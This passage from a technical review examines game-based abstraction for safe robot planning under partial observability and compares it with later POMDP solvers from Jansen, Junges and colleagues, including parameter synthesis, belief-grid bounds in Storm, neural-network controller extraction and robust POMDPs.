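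Lifting the same strategies gives the opposite trend, with the true safety probability rising from 0.9962 in the 4 × 40 corridor to 0.9976 in the 4 × 100 corridor, against an upper bound of 0.999. In the longest corridor, the failure probability allowed by the guarantee is about 70 times the true one. A planner who compared a short and a long corridor by their guarantees would conclude that the long one is much more dangerous, when it is slightly safer.

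Refinement stops the guarantee from changing with corridor length, but it closes only part of the gap. Winterer and colleagues divided the corridor into four regions and let the robot remember in which one it had seen the cleaner on the previous turn. The robot can then tell whether the cleaner is ahead or behind, and the guarantee becomes 0.9733 at every length. For the 4 × 100 corridor, the solving time rises from 101 to 1,332 seconds. The conference paper reports a better value, 0.9799, from a smaller game, and the authors do not explain the difference.

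The two rooms are the worst case. Together they measure 10 × 20 cells, and the robot cannot see through the doorway between them. In the 2017 version, the guarantee is 0.5127, although a robot that sees everything can reach 0.9999. Two cameras around the doorway raise the guarantee to 0.9978, but they double the size of the game and add about 45 seconds to the solving time.

These numbers do not separate the doorway's real danger, or the cameras' real benefit, from the effect of the adversary's extra power. In the game, the cleaner can be waiting just behind the doorway whenever the robot arrives. A cleaner that wanders at random through a room of about 100 cells would rarely be there, so the true safety without cameras is probably far above 0.5127. Lifting would have settled this, but the manuscript has no lifted value for the two rooms, even though lifting worked for the 20 × 20 room, which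 has twice as many cells.

In the 2017 version, the guaranteed probability for the room with random obstacles is 0.9976 with 10 obstacles, 0.9706 with 40, 0.6476 with 60 and 0.6210 with 70. Winterer and colleagues attribute the drop to blind spots behind the obstacles. The upper bound with 70 obstacles is 0.9896, so the best achievable probability could be anywhere between 0.6210 and 0.9896. Solving time falls from 285 seconds with 10 obstacles to 116 seconds with 70 because the two machines have fewer cells to move through.

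The sudden drop between 40 and 60 obstacles may be particular to the 2017 layout. The five random layouts in the manuscript differ considerably. More obstacles usually lower the guarantee, but in one layout they also seem to give the robot safe places. A large obstacle need not lower the guarantee much. The guarantee is 0.9978 for a 41 × 41 room with a cross in the middle, compared with 0.9921 for an open 40 × 40 room.

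### Why the robot approaches the cleaner

Winterer and colleagues also drew the robot's path through the two rooms. In three of the four pictures, the cleaner appears at the edge of the robot's view and the robot moves towards it, which is odd because one would expect the robot to keep as far away as possible. It does so in the other picture.

Following the cleaner makes sense in the game because the adversary can place the cleaner only while it is out of view, so a cleaner three cells away is less of a threat than one the robot cannot see. In the POMDP, a cleaner that has just gone out of view is still nearby and moves at random, so following it brings much less benefit.

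This habit may help explain why the lifted strategies fall short of the optimum in the smaller rooms. It evidently does little harm in large open rooms, where the lifted probability is 0.9999, but it could still waste a lot of time because the reach-avoid specification does not penalise detours.

### What the experiments leave out

The researchers did not test the method on a physical robot. In all their experiments the sensors are perfect, the robot's movements always succeed, and the planner has the cleaner's exact movement probabilities. They did not measure what happens when those probabilities are wrong.

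The game's construction suggests that the guarantee depends on correctly modelling how likely the cleaner is to come into view and how it moves while the robot can see it. Without the longer-memory refinements, the cleaner's movement between hidden cells does not affect the guarantee, because the adversary can place it in any hidden cell anyway. In the middle of an open room, the model gives a cleaner next to the robot a probability of 1/4 of driving into it, so the guarantee no longer holds if the real cleaner tends to follow the robot.

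The experiments also never include a second moving obstacle, although the method allows for several. The size of the game would be a serious problem, because for each position of the robot, a second cleaner could be in any of up to 49 visible cells or "far away", which multiplies the number of states by up to about 50. The game for the 50 × 50 room would have roughly 70 million states, and the game with one cleaner already used most of the available time.

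## Where the method stands in Jansen's POMDP research, 2018 to 2026

In June 2019, Jansen gave a talk on four ways to find strategies for POMDPs, starting with game-based abstraction. Jansen summarized the abstraction method as "Superior scalability, no completeness" and left automatic refinement as future work. The other three were controllers with a fixed amount of memory, recurrent neural networks, and strategies inferred from people playing the planning problem as an arcade game. Jansen's later papers build mainly on the controllers and the networks.

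Eleven months later, Jansen spoke at an AI safety event on *Planning under Uncertainty*, subtitled "AI Safety via Formal Verification" (Jansen, 2020). He took a deliberately "restricted view" of AI safety that covered making sure neural network controllers decide safely, giving guarantees when the system cannot observe its full state, and coping with imperfect information from sensors. The running example is a taxi that has to refuel and pick up a passenger without hitting pedestrians or cyclists.

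Game-based abstraction belongs to the part on partial observation. It uses no neural networks and assumes perfect sensors and known movement probabilities, so it contributes little to the other two parts. Jansen mentioned it only in the reading list of this talk.

### Fixing the memory in advance

A finite-state controller is a strategy with a fixed number of memory states. At each step it picks an action based on its memory state and the current observation, then updates the memory. At the UAI conference in 2018, six of the 2017 paper's seven authors, with Tim Quatmann in place of Topcu, presented what they call parameter synthesis, a way to find such controllers.

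The planner first chooses the number of memory states and pairs each one with every state of the POMDP. In this larger model, the strategy is a list of unknown probabilities, one for each action in each combination of memory state and observation, and these become the parameters. Suppose two states look the same to the agent, and it takes action a with probability q in both. If a always leads to the goal from one state but only half the time from the other, the transitions to the goal have probabilities q and q/2. Both use the same q, so the agent cannot act differently in states that it cannot tell apart. A solver then looks for parameter values that meet the specification, and a model checker computes the exact result for the values it finds.

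The search is hard because the equations multiply unknown action probabilities by unknown success probabilities. Jansen's slides describe a procedure that replaces the difficult part of each equation with a linear approximation, solves the easier problem, checks the answer with a model checker and repeats.

Choosing actions at random can partly make up for missing memory. Jansen gives an example in which an agent gets the same observation in several states and has to go up or down. If it always goes up, it reaches the goal with probability 2/3. If it goes up with probability p, where 0 < p < 1, and down otherwise, it succeeds with probability 2/3 + p/3, which approaches 1 as p does. With memory, it succeeds with certainty. In the 2017 game, by contrast, randomness never helps the robot.

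The 2019 slides report results for a small grid, where the aim is to arrive in few steps on average, and for a network protocol, where the aim is to lose few packets.

| Model | Memory states | Parameters | Strict demand | Looser demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, 17 states | 1 | 3 | 4.15 steps: impossible | 5.5 steps: under 1 s |
| Grid, 17 states | 2 | 15 | 4.15 steps: 7.4 s | 5.5 steps: under 1 s |
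| Network, 2,729 states | 1 | 276 | 10 packets: 43 s | 15 packets: 4 s |
| Network, 2,729 states | 2 | 1,783 | 10 packets: 877 s | 15 packets: 28 s |

The best possible average in the grid is 4.13 steps. The software proved in under a second that no controller with one memory state gets below 5, so a controller needs a second memory state to do better. In the network, the optimum is a loss of about 9 packets, and one memory state is enough to get down to 10. PRISM-pomdp and SolvePOMDP both ran for more than an hour on this model without finding an answer. Adding a second memory state made the search about 20 times slower, even though every controller with one memory state is also a valid controller with two.

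The worked move in the toy world shows the main difference between parameter synthesis and the game. The hidden obstacle is in location 1 with probability 0.9 and in location 2 with probability 0.1, and the robot has to move to one of them. If the robot moves to 2 with probability q, it is safe with probability 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q), so parameter synthesis finds q = 1 and a safety probability of 0.9, while the game has value 0. Parameter synthesis keeps the probabilities of the hidden positions, and its guarantee is the controller's true value. It also works for any POMDP, not just grids with moving obstacles, and does not require the agent to see that it has crashed.

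With parameter synthesis, the planner has to build the whole POMDP, once for every memory state, whereas the game avoids building it. The network model has 2,729 states, and the 10 × 10 vacuum-cleaner room already has 66,297. Like the game, parameter synthesis is sound but incomplete. If the solver finds no suitable values, a controller may still exist, perhaps with more memory.

*Finite-Memory Control of POMDPs* (Kutay, Eryilmaz and Shroff, 2026) calculates how much worse an agent with too little memory performs when it tracks an object moving around a ring. The sensor sometimes reports the object's position and otherwise reports only how far it has just moved. An agent with unlimited memory always knows where the object is. With 16 positions and four memory states, even the best controller guesses the position wrong three times out of four when the sensor reports only the movement.

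### Better solvers for the original problem

Storm soon overtook PRISM-pomdp, the main tool used for comparison in the 2017 experiments. Bork, Junges, Katoen and colleagues added a more efficient belief grid to Storm in *Verification of indefinite-horizon POMDPs* (2020). Junges and Katoen had also worked on the game-based abstraction.

Their program starts from the initial belief and adds only the grid points it reaches. Like PRISM-pomdp, it interpolates between these points. The best achievable probability is a convex function of the belief, so the interpolated value is an upper bound. The program also stops exploring wherever a simpler bound is already good enough. It then refines the grid for the observations where the approximation is worst and starts again.

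Jansen had hoped for this kind of automatic refinement in 2019, but for a different abstraction. Unlike splitting the game's blocks, refining Storm's belief grid cannot produce a false guarantee, because the grid only provides upper bounds, which are valid at any resolution.

Bork and colleagues report that Storm outperformed PRISM-pomdp by several orders of magnitude. In one of their benchmarks, which closely resembles the vacuum-cleaner problem, a drone has to reach a target while avoiding a randomly moving obstacle that it can see only at close range. The model has only 1,226 states, but PRISM-pomdp failed to solve it within an hour, even on the coarser of the two grids they tried. Storm showed in seven seconds that no strategy succeeds with probability above 0.96. A separate search through the beliefs found a strategy that achieves at least 0.84. When the drone can see further, the upper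 and lower bounds are 0.97 and 0.96.

Better upper bounds address a limitation of the 2017 method, which can rule out a safety requirement only by showing that even a robot that sees everything would fail to meet it. That test can be very weak. In a benchmark with 208 states, a vehicle has to reach a target and refuel on the way without knowing its own position. The full-information bound is 0.98, but Storm computed a true optimum of 0.67. Storm's result therefore rules out a requirement of 0.8, which the full-information bound does not.

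In 2023 Junges, Katoen and four colleagues published symbiotic synthesis, a method that combines this kind of belief exploration with a search for finite-state controllers. The journal version appeared in February 2026. Hudák, Galesloot, Jansen and colleagues chose symbiotic synthesis as the main competitor for their own method in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), because they knew of no comparable tool that handled larger models.

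### Guessing a strategy and checking it

Checking a given strategy, as lifting does, is much easier than finding a good one. Jansen put it this way in both talks: "Be lazy: guess a policy and verify!"

In a 2019 paper, Steven Carr, Jansen and colleagues used a recurrent neural network to propose strategies. They first solved the problem for an agent that sees everything, then trained the network to predict that agent's actions from the observations alone. If the model checker found that the resulting strategy was not good enough, it also identified the decisions most likely to lead to failure. The researchers improved those decisions with a small linear program and retrained the network. In 2020 Carr, Jansen and Topcu added a way to turn the network's internal memory into a finite number of memory states, so they no longer had to design the controller's memory by hand. According to Jansen,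 this method could handle larger examples than other solvers, but its strategies were not optimal.

One likely reason is that the teacher sees everything, so it never has to move just to find out where it is, as the robot in the maze of Norman and colleagues does when it first goes north. A network that imitates this teacher therefore has no examples of such moves to learn from.

Hudák and colleagues train a network without a teacher, by trial and error in a fast simulator. They extract a small controller from it, often with only three memory states, and compute the controller's exact value with Storm. They gave symbiotic synthesis and their own method about half an hour each. On a drone problem with 520,000 states, the extracted controllers succeeded with probability 0.58, against 0.40 for symbiotic synthesis. On a pursuit problem with 314,000 states, the figures were about 0.85 and 0.58.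 Symbiotic synthesis was clearly better on a rock-collecting task with 11,000 states, where its average cost was 37 and theirs was at least 48. Training needs only simulated runs, but computing the exact value still requires the full model.

In *Synthesizing POMDP Policies*, Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) use DESPOT, one of the discounted-reward solvers that Winterer and colleagues had ruled out, to suggest actions for particular histories. A learning algorithm generalises from these suggestions to a controller, and Storm computes how safe the controller is. If it is not safe enough, Storm returns a set of failed runs, and the algorithm searches them for a point where the controller's action differed from DESPOT's. Because Storm checks the controller itself, the final guarantee holds even if discounting makes DESPOT's suggestions worse.

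The results were mixed, and the models had at most a few hundred states. One task was to go right 50 times and then down, which takes a lot of memory if every cell looks the same. The new method found a controller with 53 memory states in a little over two minutes. PAYNT, a tool that tries controllers of increasing size, found none in ten minutes, while Storm solved the task in a second. On grids with randomly placed holes, PAYNT almost always succeeded within a fraction of a second, while Storm's strategies had a guaranteed safety of 0. Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that no single method is best and recommend using several.

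They also write that controllers extracted from recurrent networks come without formal guarantees, and cite work by Carr, Jansen and Topcu. Hudák and colleagues describe the same work as verified. Extraction provides no guarantee, because the controller only imitates the network. The model checker provides the guarantee afterwards, for the controller but not for the network.

### When the probabilities are unknown

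The methods described so far all use the obstacle's exact movement probabilities, at least for the final check. *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (Junges, Jansen and Seshia, 2020; published at CAV 2021) presents a method that requires only the set of possible movements. It handles the strictest requirement, that the agent reach the goal with probability 1 and a bad state with probability 0.

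For this demand, it matters only whether each hidden state is possible, not how likely it is. Junges and colleagues therefore replace the belief with its support, the set of states that have a positive probability. A POMDP has infinitely many beliefs but only finitely many supports, so the problem becomes decidable. The number of supports can still grow exponentially with the number of states, so the researchers avoid listing them all by working backwards from the goal. They use a solver for logical formulas to find situations from which a simple strategy leads to one already known to be safe. They report that this works for models with billions of supports. The 2017 refinement that records which regions could contain the obstacle uses a coarser version of the same idea.

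The result is a set of situations from which the agent can still meet the demand. This set can serve as a shield for an agent learning by trial and error, by blocking every action that might lead out of it. It would not help in the open rooms of 2017, where even a robot that sees everything has some risk of collision. No strategy meets the demand from the start in those rooms, so the game's guarantee of 0.97 or 0.99 is more useful.

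A less drastic option is to give each probability a range. In the 2020 talk, Jansen presented work with Marnix Suilen, Murat Cubuktepe and Topcu on controllers that meet the specification for every combination of probabilities within given ranges, such as 0.3 to 0.7. This adds infinitely many constraints to the optimisation problem used in parameter synthesis, one for each combination. The researchers make the problem finite by checking only the extreme points of the ranges.

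Such a problem is also a game against an adversary, and in 2024 Eline Bovy, Suilen, Junges and Jansen published a paper on game semantics for these models. This adversary chooses probabilities, while the 2017 adversary chooses where the obstacle is. Suppose the planner in the worked move knows only that the obstacle is in location 1 with a probability between 0.8 and 0.95. The adversary that controls the probability chooses 0.8, so moving to location 2 is still safe with probability 0.8. The 2017 adversary places the obstacle in location 2, so the robot's guaranteed probability of safety is 0.

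In 2025 Maris Galesloot, Jansen and colleagues studied a version of the problem in which the true model is one of a finite list and the controller has to do well in the worst of them. Their method repeatedly improves the controller against whichever model is currently the worst. Hudák and colleagues adapted their own learning method to this setting by adding each new worst case to the training set. On a problem with 262,000 states, moving obstacles and 400 possible models, the best controllers from Hudák's method had a worst-case score of −76, compared with −2,037 for Galesloot's method. Galesloot's method was slightly better on the smallest problem, a rover with 86 states and 6,000 possible models.

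### How later papers treat the game method

None of these later papers tests the game method on its own benchmarks, not even on the 2020 drone problem, which would have suited it well. Any mentions of it are brief. Bork and colleagues cite it among methods that limit the strategy's memory in advance, which they consider unsuitable for proving that no better strategy exists. Hudák and colleagues name it in a single clause of their related work. *Analysis for POMDPs*, an undated overview on Junges's website, describes it as a successful way to find controllers and lists it after parameter synthesis and symbiotic synthesis.

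Winterer also moved on to other methods, writing papers with Wimmer, Jansen and Becker in 2020 and 2024 on simple strategies for POMDPs. Hudák and colleagues group the 2024 paper with methods based on mixed-integer linear programming, in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers.

The method's main advantage, that it doesn't need to build the POMDP, is still unusual. The largest single POMDP that Hudák and colleagues solved has 520,000 states, far fewer than the estimated tens of millions for the 50 × 50 room. But size is a poor guide to difficulty, so the game method isn't necessarily the stronger solver. None of the papers above reports results for the newer solvers on the grids with a doorway or many obstacles, where the game's guarantees were weakest.
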